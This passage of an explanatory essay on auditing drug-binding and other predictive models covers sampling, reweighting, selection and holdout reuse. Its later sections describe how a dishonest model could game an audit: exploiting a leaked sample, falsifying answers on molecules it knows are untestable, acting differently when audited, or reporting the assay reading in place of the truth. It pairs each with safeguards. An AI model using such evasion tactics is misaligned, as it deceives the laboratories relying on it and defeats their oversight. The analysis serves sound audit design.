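Repeating assays can also reduce the noise. If the laboratory assays each molecule twice, runs a third assay when the first two differ, and takes the majority result, its error rate falls from 2% to 0.12%. The model with a 0.5% error rate would then disagree with the results 0.62% of the time, and the model with a 0.1% error rate would disagree 0.22% of the time, a much clearer difference. However, 100 assays would cover only about 49 molecules. For the 95%-accurate model, the standard error would be 3.1 points, worse than the 2.6 points from 100 single assays with a known noise rate. Repeating assays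 is therefore mainly useful for auditing models that are at least about as accurate as the assay.

Repeats also can't reveal a mistake that the laboratory makes every time. If the laboratory always stops the binding experiment too early, the repeats will give similar results, but all of them will be wrong.

A different kind of assay can catch an experiment's mistake if it doesn't share the fault. In cross-linking, for instance, chemists link parts of a protein that lie close together, often while the protein is inside the cell, then identify the linked pairs. A structure is doubtful if it puts a linked pair too far apart. *AlphaFold two years on* cites a study in which confident AlphaFold models were consistent with 92% of the links in proteins that had no experimental structure. For experimental structures, the figure was 89% to 99%. This is good evidence that the models are broadly right,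 but a link only limits the distance between two points, so it can't confirm the position of every atom.

New experimental structures may also be less independent of AlphaFold than older ones. Crystallographers now use its predictions as starting points, and NMR researchers can take distances from them for their calculations. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold* warns that this could bias the resulting structure. An auditor who compares AlphaFold with such a structure may partly be comparing AlphaFold with its own predictions.

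If no method is fully reliable, statisticians can use a *latent-class model*, which treats the true answer as hidden and estimates every method's error rate from the pattern of agreements. Suppose the laboratory has the model M and two assays, A and B. If their errors are independent and each is equally likely to be wrong about binders and non-binders, the model's error rate m satisfies

(1 − 2m)² = (1 − 2d_MA)(1 − 2d_MB)/(1 − 2d_AB),

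where d_MA is the rate at which M and A disagree, and so on. If A errs on 2% of molecules, B on 3% and the model on 0.5%, the three disagreement rates are 2.48%, 3.47% and 4.88%. The formula then correctly gives 0.5%, without anyone knowing the truth about a single molecule.

The formula's estimate can be badly wrong if the errors aren't independent. If both assays are wrong on the same 1% of molecules, the formula estimates the model's error rate at 1.5%, three times the true rate. If all of the model's errors fall on molecules where assay A is also wrong, the estimate is about zero.

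The data can't show which assumption is right, because the three disagreement rates are all needed to estimate the three unknown error rates, leaving none to test the fit. The FDA warns that different latent-class models can fit the same data equally well and produce very different estimates, so it recommends reporting results under several sets of assumptions.

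## Does a passed audit cover predictions that were never tested?

If the auditor drew the 100 assayed molecules at random, the estimated error rate also covers the 9,900 that remain untested. It does not automatically cover molecules from another collection, even if the laboratory could assay them. It is least informative about molecules that no feasible experiment can test.

### Moving to another population

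In the audited pool, a tenth of the molecules were hard, and the model was wrong on 41% of those and 1% of the easy ones. Suppose the laboratory now buys a collection in which half the molecules are hard. If the error rates within the two groups stay the same, the model's overall error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

The auditor can estimate the error rate on a new collection without new assays by reweighting the old results. Each result's weight is its group's share of the new collection divided by that group's share of the old pool. If hard molecules make up 10% of the old pool and half of the new collection, each hard molecule gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each easy one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If the audit found 4 errors among 10 hard molecules and 1 among 90 easy ones, the estimated error rate is (4 × 5 + 1 × 0.56)/100, or 20.6%.

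This estimate is rough because half of it depends on ten assays. Its standard error is about 7.8 percentage points, and testing 27 random assays from the new collection would give an equally precise estimate. Reweighting is therefore mainly useful when new assays are impossible or very expensive.

Reweighting also assumes *covariate shift*, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Under this assumption, the mix of cases can change while the relationship between a case's features and its outcome stays the same. The model must therefore be as likely to be wrong on a hard molecule in the new collection as on one in the old pool. If it is wrong on 60% of the new hard molecules, its error rate on the new collection is 30.5%, but the reweighted estimate will still centre on 21%, and more assays from the old pool won't reveal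 the mistake.

The other condition is *overlap*, which means that every kind of case in the new population must have had some chance of being tested in the old one. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) explains that reweighting is unbiased when covariate shift and overlap both hold. Suppose a fifth of the new collection consists of macrocycles, molecules built around a large ring, and the old pool had none. Their weight would be 0.2/0, which is undefined. Even if the auditor knows that the model errs on 5% of the other molecules, the overall error rate could be anything from 4% (no macrocycle wrong) to 24% (all of them wrong).

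The estimate is also unreliable when the old molecules include only a few of the relevant kind. If 10 of the 10,000 old molecules were macrocycles, each would have a weight of 200. Most random samples of 100 would miss all of them, as with the ten dangerous molecules. In the remaining samples, each wrong prediction for a macrocycle would add 200 percentage points to the estimate.

Describing the molecules in more detail makes covariate shift more believable but overlap less likely. Suppose an auditor describes each molecule by 20 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 40% of the old pool and 60% of the new collection. A molecule with all 20 features gets a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If the errors are unrelated to the weights, 100 reweighted assays are only about as informative as 5 random ones from the new collection. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional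 Covariates* (2017) proves that, in several settings, a strict form of overlap can hold as the number of features grows only if the average difference between the two populations shrinks towards zero.

Auditors can shrink extreme weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, a method that Shimodaira proposed for training models. This makes the estimate steadier but moves it closer to the value for the old population. With a power of one half, and the weights rescaled to average 1, the estimate for the half-hard collection would centre on 11% instead of 21%.

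None of this helps with a kind of molecule that the audit could not have included. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) notes that neither later adjustment nor data on more features can repair such a gap, and that almost every experimental study has one. The auditor can leave the macrocycles out, but the result then describes only four-fifths of the collection. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) instead extrapolates with a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. This is less misleading than a narrow interval, but how fast the uncertainty grows depends on assumptions that could be tested only on the missing cases.

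### Why the best predictions disappoint

A laboratory can also create a new population by selecting only the molecules with the best predictions from its own pool. Suppose a model predicts binding-strength scores whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The predictions then have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, of which only 1 comes from real differences between molecules. A molecule's expected true score is therefore 1/1.25, or 0.8, times its predicted score. A molecule predicted at 4 has an expected true score of 3.2.

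An audit of the whole pool would correctly find that the errors average zero and are typically about 0.5 in size. But a prediction of 4 is too high by 0.8 on average, with a root mean square error of about 0.92. If the laboratory picks the molecules with the 100 highest predictions out of 10,000, their predicted scores will average about 3.0 and their true scores about 2.4. A random sample of 100 molecules will contain only one of these picks on average.

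Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions, and the same effect also inflates the winning score in a contest such as CASP. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best one, whose average overestimate is zero.

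The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three equally good options and independent estimates, and 1.54 with ten. It falls as the true differences between options grow, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen on merit, but it falls more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

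Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand, which lowers a prediction of 4 to 3.2. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities are supposed to come from. In an audit, they can come from the assays. If the auditor plots the true scores of 100 random molecules against their predictions, the fitted line will have a slope of about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.04. (A slope of 1 would mean that training had already shrunk the predictions by the right amount.) But about 70% of such samples contain no prediction above 3, so the auditor has to assume that the relationship stays linear up to 4. It is safer to assay some of the picks. With 20 random assays from the top 100, the laboratory could estimate the average overstatement of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.1.

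Mudd (2026) reports in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a similar automatic correction reduced bias and improved interval coverage compared with existing methods in evaluations at Meta.

In drug discovery, the curse can get worse as the number of candidates grows. Docking programs score how well a molecule fits into a protein, and chemists now use them to search libraries of billions of molecules. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* warns that larger libraries are more likely to include molecules that score well only because of a flaw in the scoring.

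The top-scoring molecules can be the best available even when they are worse than predicted. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares searches of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules for the same protein. The larger search found stronger binders, and its hit rate was higher among the best scores, although the smaller search tested only 34 molecules.

### Controlling the share of false picks

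If the laboratory only needs to know which molecules bind, it can limit the share of false picks directly. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, introduced a method for this called *conformal selection*. The laboratory first decides what share of false picks, q, it will tolerate on average. In the yes-or-no case, the version that Jin and Candès recommend works roughly as follows:

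1. The laboratory assays a random sample of n molecules that the model did not train on.
2. For each of the m untested molecules, it counts the tested non-binders to which the model gave a higher score. It adds 1 and divides by n + 1. The result is the molecule's *p-value*, which is low if few tested non-binders scored as high.
3. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th one is at most qk/m.
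4. It picks the k molecules with the lowest p-values. If no k satisfies the condition, it picks none.

At most a share q of the picks will be false, on average over repeated samples. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will usually produce a short or empty list. The main assumption is that the tested and untested molecules are *exchangeable*, meaning that each was equally likely to end up in the tested group. Drawing the sample at random from a fixed library ensures this.

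Jin and Candès tried the method on 41,127 compounds from an HIV drug screen, of which about 3% were active. For comparison, they first used a standard method that gave each compound a set of possible answers containing the truth 90% of the time. When they picked the compounds whose set contained only "active", about 80% of the picks were inactive. When the sets contained the truth 99% of the time, more than 35% of the picks were still inactive. The sets were reliable on average over the whole test set, but their errors were concentrated among the picks.

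Conformal selection stayed within its limits. The table shows averages over 100 random splits of the data, each with about 8,200 compounds for calibration and about 8,200 to choose from.

| Allowed share of false picks | Actual share | Compounds picked | Active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 26 | 8% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 64 | 17% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41% |

A budget of 100 assays is much more restrictive. The lowest possible p-value is 1/101, so with 9,900 untested molecules and a limit of 10%, the method can't return a list of fewer than 981 molecules. (A variant with random tie-breaking can occasionally return a shorter one.) Even if no tested non-binder scores above a certain level, about 98 untested ones still might, so the list has to be long enough for 98 false picks to make up only a tenth of it. The laboratory would have to assay half the pool before the method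 could return a list of ten.

If the laboratory first narrows the pool to the 1,000 molecules with the highest scores, then picks 100 of those at random to assay, the shortest possible list falls to 90. The guarantee still holds because the laboratory chose the smaller pool before seeing any results.

The limit holds on average across lists, so a particular list can contain more false picks. Jin and Candès also warn that it can fail if the tested molecules come from a different population than the untested ones. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) adds weights to correct for this difference, but the weights also require the two populations to overlap. For numerical predictions, *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) constructs ranges meant to stay valid for the selected cases, and *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative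 and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) controls the share of reported ranges that miss the true value.

### Using the same test set again

A random sample also gives a fair estimate of a model's error rate only if the model does not depend on the sample's results. Suppose the audit finds 5 errors in 100, and the developers correct exactly those five predictions. The model now scores 100% on the same sample but still makes 495 errors in the pool of 10,000, so its true error rate has only fallen from 5% to 4.95%.

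Real developers usually try a change, check the score, keep the change if the score goes up, and try another. Each decision adds a little information about the test cases to the model, and some of the changes they keep will, by luck, have helped only on those cases.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 random features and one of two labels assigned at random, so no model could be expected to be right more than half the time on new cases. They kept the features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a simple model. The model appeared to be over 63% accurate on the test set, which they had also used to choose the features.

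If the developers list every version in advance, the correction is easy. To be 95% sure that none of 20 bounds is too low, the auditor can allow each a 0.25% risk of error instead of 5%. With no errors on 100 assays, the auditor can then certify an error rate below 5.8% rather than 2.95%. A single test on 50 new assays would give the same bound. The correction doesn't work if the developers invent each version after seeing how the last one scored, because nobody can list the versions they would have tried if the scores had been different.

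Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* for this situation. Developers can look at the training data freely but can query the test set only through a program called Thresholdout. The program compares a model's average scores on the training and test sets. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the test cases. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false gain.

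The method was designed for large test sets. The theorem requires more than a million test cases to guarantee ten answers to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend its constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 test cases, but that is still a hundred times the laboratory's budget of 100 assays. With so few assays, it is better to withhold the results from the developers until the model is final. If the developers need feedback earlier, the laboratory can share the results of some assays and keep the rest for a single final test.

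### Cases that no experiment can reach

Some predictions can never be tested. A molecule may break down before the assay is finished, a complex may be too large for the instrument, or a side effect may take thirty years to appear. Overlap fails completely for these predictions. If a fifth of a collection is untestable, the 4% to 24% range from the macrocycle example applies again, but the laboratory can't narrow it by buying more assays.

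As with the proteins that drop out of CASP, whatever prevents the experiment may also make the prediction harder. A larger molecule has more interactions for the model to get right. An unstable one may change while the model treats it as fixed, and a long wait for the outcome gives other causes more time to interfere. The model will also have had few such cases to learn from, since nobody could measure them. But an obstacle unrelated to the chemistry, such as the laboratory lacking a licence to handle the molecule, gives no particular reason to expect a worse prediction.

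People often argue that a model with a long record of success on testable cases deserves trust on untestable ones. The argument has three premises:

- The model is accurate on the testable cases.
- Whatever makes the other cases untestable doesn't also make the model more likely to be wrong.
- The model arrives at its predictions in the same way for both. (A dishonest model might not.)

An ordinary audit supports only a claim about testable cases. One model might err on 5% of all molecules, and another on 5% of the testable ones and 50% of the rest. An audit would be equally likely to get any given set of results from either model, so even 100,000 assays wouldn't help the auditor tell them apart.

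The argument failed in one case from quantum chemistry. Chemists use two very accurate methods, diffusion Monte Carlo and a form of coupled-cluster theory called CCSD(T), to calculate how strongly molecules attract each other. The methods solve the same equation in different ways, and both had proved accurate for small organic molecules. *Interactions between Large Molecules* (2020) applied them to larger complexes, where researchers expected them to agree. They did for some, but differed by as much as 8 kilocalories per mole for a few. If an error of that size carried over fully to binding strength, it would change K_D by a factor of about 700,000 at room temperature.

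At least one of the methods must therefore have been much less accurate on those complexes than its record suggested. Both are based on physical theory, so they seem more likely to generalise than a learned model. Chemists also use their results as reference data for machine-learning models, so an error could spread to those models. *Understanding Discrepancies of Wavefunction Theories for Large Molecules* (2024) calls the disagreements alarming, and *Systematic discrepancies between reference methods for non-covalent interactions within the S66 dataset* (2024) says their cause is debated.

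*Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems* (2026) also notes that the complexes were too large for more elaborate methods that might have settled the disagreement. It describes another approach, building a series of molecules from repeated units and tracking how the calculated attraction changes as they grow. For a pair of coronene molecules (flat sheets of seven carbon rings), it reports a difference of at most 3.5% between CCSD(T) and a more elaborate version, whereas the two original methods had differed by 12%. This suggests that the effects CCSD(T) leaves out explain only part of the gap.

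An auditor can look for evidence that a model is less accurate on molecules that can't be tested. If those molecules are too large to test, the auditor can save some assays for the largest ones the laboratory can handle. Suppose a model that generalises well would err on 5% of these, and one that gets worse with size would err on 20%. If 30 assays reveal one error, that is about 37 times as likely under the 5% rate as under the 20% rate. These assays give much better evidence about the untestable molecules than 30 more on ordinary molecules would, though they can't rule out a sudden failure just beyond the largest size tested.

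Weather forecasting offers mixed evidence on how far such generalisation goes. After a rare storm, forecasters can check whether a model with a good average record also predicted that storm well. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than them on the few that turned suddenly.

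Newer models have done better on tracks. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that an AI model called FGN forecast tracks better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. Its lead in overall forecast scores was also larger around cyclones than over the whole globe, which suggests that it doesn't work only in ordinary weather. But FGN still underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, when the physics-based system was more accurate.

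A laboratory that must rely on untestable predictions can at least state how much worse it assumes them to be. If four-fifths of a collection is testable, the model might be wrong on 5% of that part. If the laboratory assumes that the error rate for the rest is at most three times as high, or 15%, the overall error rate is at most 7%. The assays can support the 5%, but the factor of three is a judgement, so readers should be able to see it and substitute their own.

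## Can a model pass the audit without knowing the truth?

So far, we have considered mistakes that the model wasn't optimized to hide. A model could instead be optimized to pass the audit, perhaps because its training rewarded good scores. Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1990s, with a weather forecaster in place of the model. They ask whether a test can distinguish a forecaster who knows the true chance of rain from one who knows only how the test works. Olszewski (2015) calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing" in *Calibration and Expert Testing*.

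### Calibration without knowledge

Each day, the forecaster announces a probability of rain and then sees whether it rains. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and so on for every other value. The calibration score measures how far they are from this:

Σ (share of days with forecast p) × (share of those days with rain − p)².

A score of zero is perfect. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) compares three forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. The last column adds the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain).

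| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on wet days | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The third is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful. Foster and Hart (2023) use the first two rows to show that the Brier score can distinguish between forecasters who are equally well calibrated.

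The first forecaster knows how often it rains, but a forecaster can pass without knowing even that. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who randomises can avoid this, because Nature can't know the next forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that this forecaster can bring forecasts and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together, whatever the weather does. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N. For an error of at most 0.1, 1,000 days are enough.

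### Sandroni's theorem

Calibration is a weak test, but a forecaster can also pass many stricter tests without knowing the truth. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed this for any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and gives a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. By randomising in the right way, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

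Suppose a laboratory assays 100 molecules one by one, and before each assay a forecaster states the probability that the molecule binds. The auditor counts a forecast as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%, with exactly 50% counting as a prediction of binding. An informed forecaster must pass at least 95% of the time, even in the worst case, where every molecule has a 50% chance of binding and the forecaster is right only half the time. The auditor therefore can't require more than 42 correct forecasts out of 100, which the informed forecaster achieves 95.6% of the time in that case. But someone who flips a coin for each molecule also gets at least 42 right 95.6% of the time, whichever molecules bind.

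The general proof relies on the *minimax theorem*. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, as a set of probabilities for the outcomes, the forecaster could repeat those probabilities, whatever they were, and pass 95% of the time, because the test passes a truthful forecaster that often. Under certain technical conditions, the minimax theorem guarantees that announcing a strategy first is no disadvantage in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a single randomised strategy (the coin flip, in the small case) that passes 95% of the time against anything Nature does.

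Keeping the test secret doesn't help. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones, and if each of those passes a forecaster who knows the truth, so does the mixture. Shmaya later extended the impossibility result to essentially every test of day-by-day forecasts, without assuming that the test reaches a verdict in finite time. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) report in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but that these have to use contingent predictions, such as what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently.

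### Why an accuracy threshold still works

Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply to an audit of accuracy, because its second condition requires a test that an informed forecaster passes in every possible world. To certify an error rate below 10% with 100 assays, the auditor can allow at most 4 errors. If binding were a coin flip, an informed forecaster would pass about 3 times in a trillion trillion attempts, the same as a guesser.

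The laboratory wants to know whether the predictions are right, not whether they are the best anyone could make, so if nobody could predict binding, it would want the model to fail. In practice, a molecule's K_D under given conditions is a fixed quantity, so a model with the right values could answer every question correctly. But noisy assays can still make even a perfect model fail.

The auditor has to assume that the property is predictable enough for a good model to reach the threshold. Foster and Vohra find the same need for prior knowledge in tests based on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The lowest achievable average log loss depends on how unpredictable the weather is, so an auditor who wants to pass everyone who achieves it has to know its value beforehand.

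Other researchers have relaxed the condition more carefully. Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if informed forecasters may fail with a small probability, judged by the tester's prior beliefs. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) limits the forecaster to theories that are learnable from data. The forecaster must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An informed forecaster passes this test, and an uninformed one can't manipulate it.

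### Fixing the predictions before drawing the sample

A guesser can't reach the threshold on the tested molecules, but the laboratory also cares about the other 9,900. Whether the result extends to them depends on the order of three steps:

1. The model gives a prediction for every molecule in the pool, and the auditor saves the list. Publishing a cryptographic hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file) proves later that nobody altered it.
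2. The auditor draws 100 molecules at random, by a method that the model can neither predict nor influence.
3. The laboratory assays all 100 and compares the results with the saved list.

Once the list is final, the chance that a random sample misses every error depends only on how many errors the list contains, not on which molecules they are or why the model got them wrong. With 300 errors, the chance is 4.7%, even if the model deliberately chose which 300 molecules to get wrong. Randomising between lists with at least 300 errors doesn't help it either, because an average of chances that are all at most 4.7% can't exceed 4.7%. If the sample contains no errors, the auditor can therefore certify an error rate below 2.95%, whether or not the model is honest, because the guarantee relies only on the randomness of the auditor's draw.

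Reversing the first two steps removes the guarantee. A model given the sample in advance could answer those 100 questions carefully and guess the rest. The auditor would then certify an error rate below 3% when the true rate was about 50%. A partial leak has a similar effect. Suppose the laboratory never tests the 2,000 molecules it doesn't have in stock. A model with that information could get all of those wrong and the other 8,000 right, and no sample from the stock would reveal the 20% error rate. A model that can distinguish an audit from ordinary use may also behave differently in the two, so the auditor should test the same saved predictions that the laboratory will act on.

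Even a properly drawn sample can bound only the number of errors, not the harm they do. A dishonest model could mislabel exactly the ten molecules that disturb the heartbeat and get everything else right, which an honest model would do only by bad luck. The dishonest model would be 99.9% accurate, and a random sample of 100 would probably miss all ten errors. Testing molecules from the chemist's shortlist of 200 suspects still helps, provided the chemist compiled the list without relying on the model.

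Active testing gives a dishonest model more to exploit. If the model can predict the surrogate's outputs, it can place its errors where the surrogate predicts none, such as in the chemical family that 99 audits in 100 would miss. Choosing part of the sample at random limits this, because the model can't influence those choices.

### Comparing two forecasters

Sandroni's theorem concerns a forecaster tested alone. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) considers two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. For each forecaster, the test multiplies the probabilities they gave to what happened, then picks the forecaster with the higher product.

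Suppose each day has a 90% chance of rain. The informed forecaster says 90%, and the other says 50%. Every wet day multiplies the informed forecaster's relative score by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and every dry day multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Six wet days in a row are enough for a lead of 20 to 1, and reaching that lead takes about nine days on average. By Ville's inequality, which also underlies confidence sequences, any rival has at most a 5% chance of ever getting 20 times ahead of the informed forecaster, whatever strategy the rival uses.

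Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain why a second forecaster makes such a difference. Suppose a coin flip sets the chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. A lone forecaster who says 50% on the first day is exactly right about the combined process, so a test that passes correct forecasts can't reject that one. A rival who knows how the coin landed will say 90% or 10%, and will probably beat the forecaster who said 50%.

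*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses *cross-calibration* instead. The tester groups the days by both forecasters' predictions and checks whether each prediction matches how often the event happened in that group. If one forecaster keeps saying 40% on the days when the other says 30%, the frequency can't match both, so at least one will fail. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. One who doesn't know them will fail except under a set of true probabilities that is small in a topological sense, though not necessarily improbable.

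Feinberg and Stewart also have a strict version of their test for when no forecaster is informed. Two false forecasters can both pass it only on a similarly small set of outcomes, as long as they can't coordinate their random choices. However, some informed forecasters also fail the strict version.

These are mostly long-run results, and 100 assays may be too few to benefit from them. Telling a 40% frequency from a 30% one takes about 140 days on which one forecaster says 40% and the other says 30%. That number allows a 5% chance of rejecting the 30% forecast when it is right and gives an 80% chance of rejecting it when the true frequency is 40%. Yes-or-no predictions are easier to check, because when two forecasters disagree about a case, one assay shows which of them is right.

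Comparative tests also have a weakness. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that several ignorant forecasters, working independently, can all pass one. If a forecaster knows the rival's method in advance, the rival becomes part of a known test and Sandroni's theorem applies again. The two must therefore commit to their predictions without seeing each other's. For a superhuman predictor, the only informed rival may be another model that the laboratory has no more reason to trust.

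### How hard is it to fake knowledge?

Sandroni proved that a strategy for passing exists, but the forecaster still has to compute it. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed a test that would make this extremely hard. It treats the sequence of outcomes as a code for a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors, such as 91 followed by 13 and 7. The forecaster fails only if the factors are right and the forecaster, once the number was known, had given them a probability below, say, 5%.

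An informed forecaster passes at least 95% of the time. Each number has only one correct factorisation, so if the forecaster truthfully gave it a probability below 5%, it will appear less than 5% of the time. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster must give at least 5% to the correct factors of every number. Anyone who drew 59 random answers from its forecast for a number would then have a 95% chance of finding the factors. No known method can do this efficiently for large numbers on ordinary computers, and much of modern encryption depends on that difficulty. The test, by contrast, is quick to run. A second test in the same paper would require the ignorant forecaster to solve problems that computer scientists believe are even harder.

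This protection doesn't extend to commonly used tests. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that known, efficient strategies can manipulate every calibration test. An auditor who checks only calibration therefore can't assume that the model lacks the computing power to pass without knowing the truth.

### Predicting a measurement and reporting the truth

The random audit compares predictions with assay results, but the laboratory wants to know whether the molecules bind. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this kind of gap in his 2020 essay *Inaccessible Information*. In one of his examples, a model predicts what Alice will say next, which anyone can check by listening to her. To make the prediction, the model may have inferred what she is thinking, but nobody can check its answers about her thoughts in the same way.

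*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, develops the problem through the example of an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predicted video will look normal, even if the system contains the information that the diamond is gone. The researchers want to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions using that internal information. One possible reporter gives answers that match the information. Another predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can see the truth, so training on those cases can't separate them. When people are fooled, training on the answers those people give favours the second reporter.

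Suppose the assay detects binding by light, and 100 of the 10,000 molecules don't bind but glow by themselves, so the assay reads them as binders. Model T reports the truth about every molecule, so it disagrees with the assay on those 100. Model R predicts the assay's reading and never disagrees with it. The audit will rank R above T if it tests any of the glowing molecules and equal to T if it doesn't, even though R is wrong about all 100. R may even have learned a representation of which molecules glow without binding, since it had to recognise them to predict the false readings, but the audit doesn't reward it for reporting that they don't bind.

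In this case, the laboratory can tell R and T apart. A chemist can find the glowing molecules by measuring them without the protein, then test a few with an assay that doesn't use light. In five such tests, R would be wrong and T right every time. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers harder cases, in which every available measurement is misleading or nobody knows what to look for. It examines a series of training strategies and describes, for each, a situation in which the strategy could still produce the wrong reporter.

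### Cases that the model knows nobody can test

An honest model may generalise badly to molecules that no experiment can test, and a dishonest one can mislead people about them without any risk of detection. If 2,000 of the 10,000 molecules are untestable and the model can identify them, it can answer correctly on the 8,000 testable molecules and reverse its answers on the rest. It will then pass every audit of the testable molecules, even though 20% of its answers overall are wrong. Saving some assays for the largest testable molecules won't reveal this, because that method relies on accuracy declining with size, and this model's accuracy drops only where testing stops.

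A model that gives false answers is more likely to be caught if it doesn't know which molecules will remain untestable. An auditor can save its predictions today and check them when a better instrument arrives. If the model's answers for all 2,000 molecules are false and each molecule has an independent 1% chance of becoming testable, about 20 of those answers will eventually be exposed, and the chance that none will is about 2 in a billion. But a model that lies about only one molecule has a 99% chance of never being caught. Later exposure is also little use to a laboratory that has to act on the predictions now.

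## Can an untrusted model help its own auditor?

An auditor could ask for help from the model, or from the company selling it, without trusting either. Measuring the model's error rate doesn't require this help, since a random sample of its saved predictions gives a valid estimate whether or not the model is honest. But the error rate alone doesn't show whether a much better model is possible, and random sampling is a slow way to find the one bad step in a long argument. An untrusted helper can reduce the number of experiments needed for both problems.

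### Proving that nothing much better exists

Suppose the laboratory wants a rule that chemists can apply by hand, such as "predict binding if the molecule's fat-solubility is above a certain cut-off". A company offers a cut-off that is wrong on 20% of the pool. Random assays can confirm the 20% error rate, but they can't establish whether another cut-off would do much better.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call this problem *PAC verification*, after "probably approximately correct" learning. The company is the *prover* and the laboratory is the *verifier*. The company claims that its rule's error rate is at most a small margin, ε, above that of the best rule in a stated class. A protocol for checking the claim needs two properties:

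- *Completeness*: if the prover is honest, the verifier will probably (say, 95% of the time) end up with a rule that meets the claim.
- *Soundness*: whatever a dishonest prover does, and however much computing power it has, the verifier has only a small chance (say, 5%) of accepting a rule that doesn't meet the claim.

With a single cut-off, the company can use its own errors to prove a minimum error rate for every possible cut-off. For example, if its errors are 1,000 binders below the cut-off and 1,000 non-binders above it, each 10% of the pool, a lower cut-off will still get those non-binders wrong and a higher one will still miss those binders. Every possible cut-off is then wrong on at least 10% of the pool. The laboratory only has to check, with random assays, that each kind of error makes up about 10% of the pool. If the two kinds are uneven, the company names two points instead of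 one, and counts the binders below the lower point and the non-binders above the upper one.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this a *certificate of loss*. It can understate the lowest achievable error rate by a factor of two. In the example, the best cut-off might be wrong on 20% of the pool, but the certificate only rules out error rates below 10%.

### How many assays the prover saves

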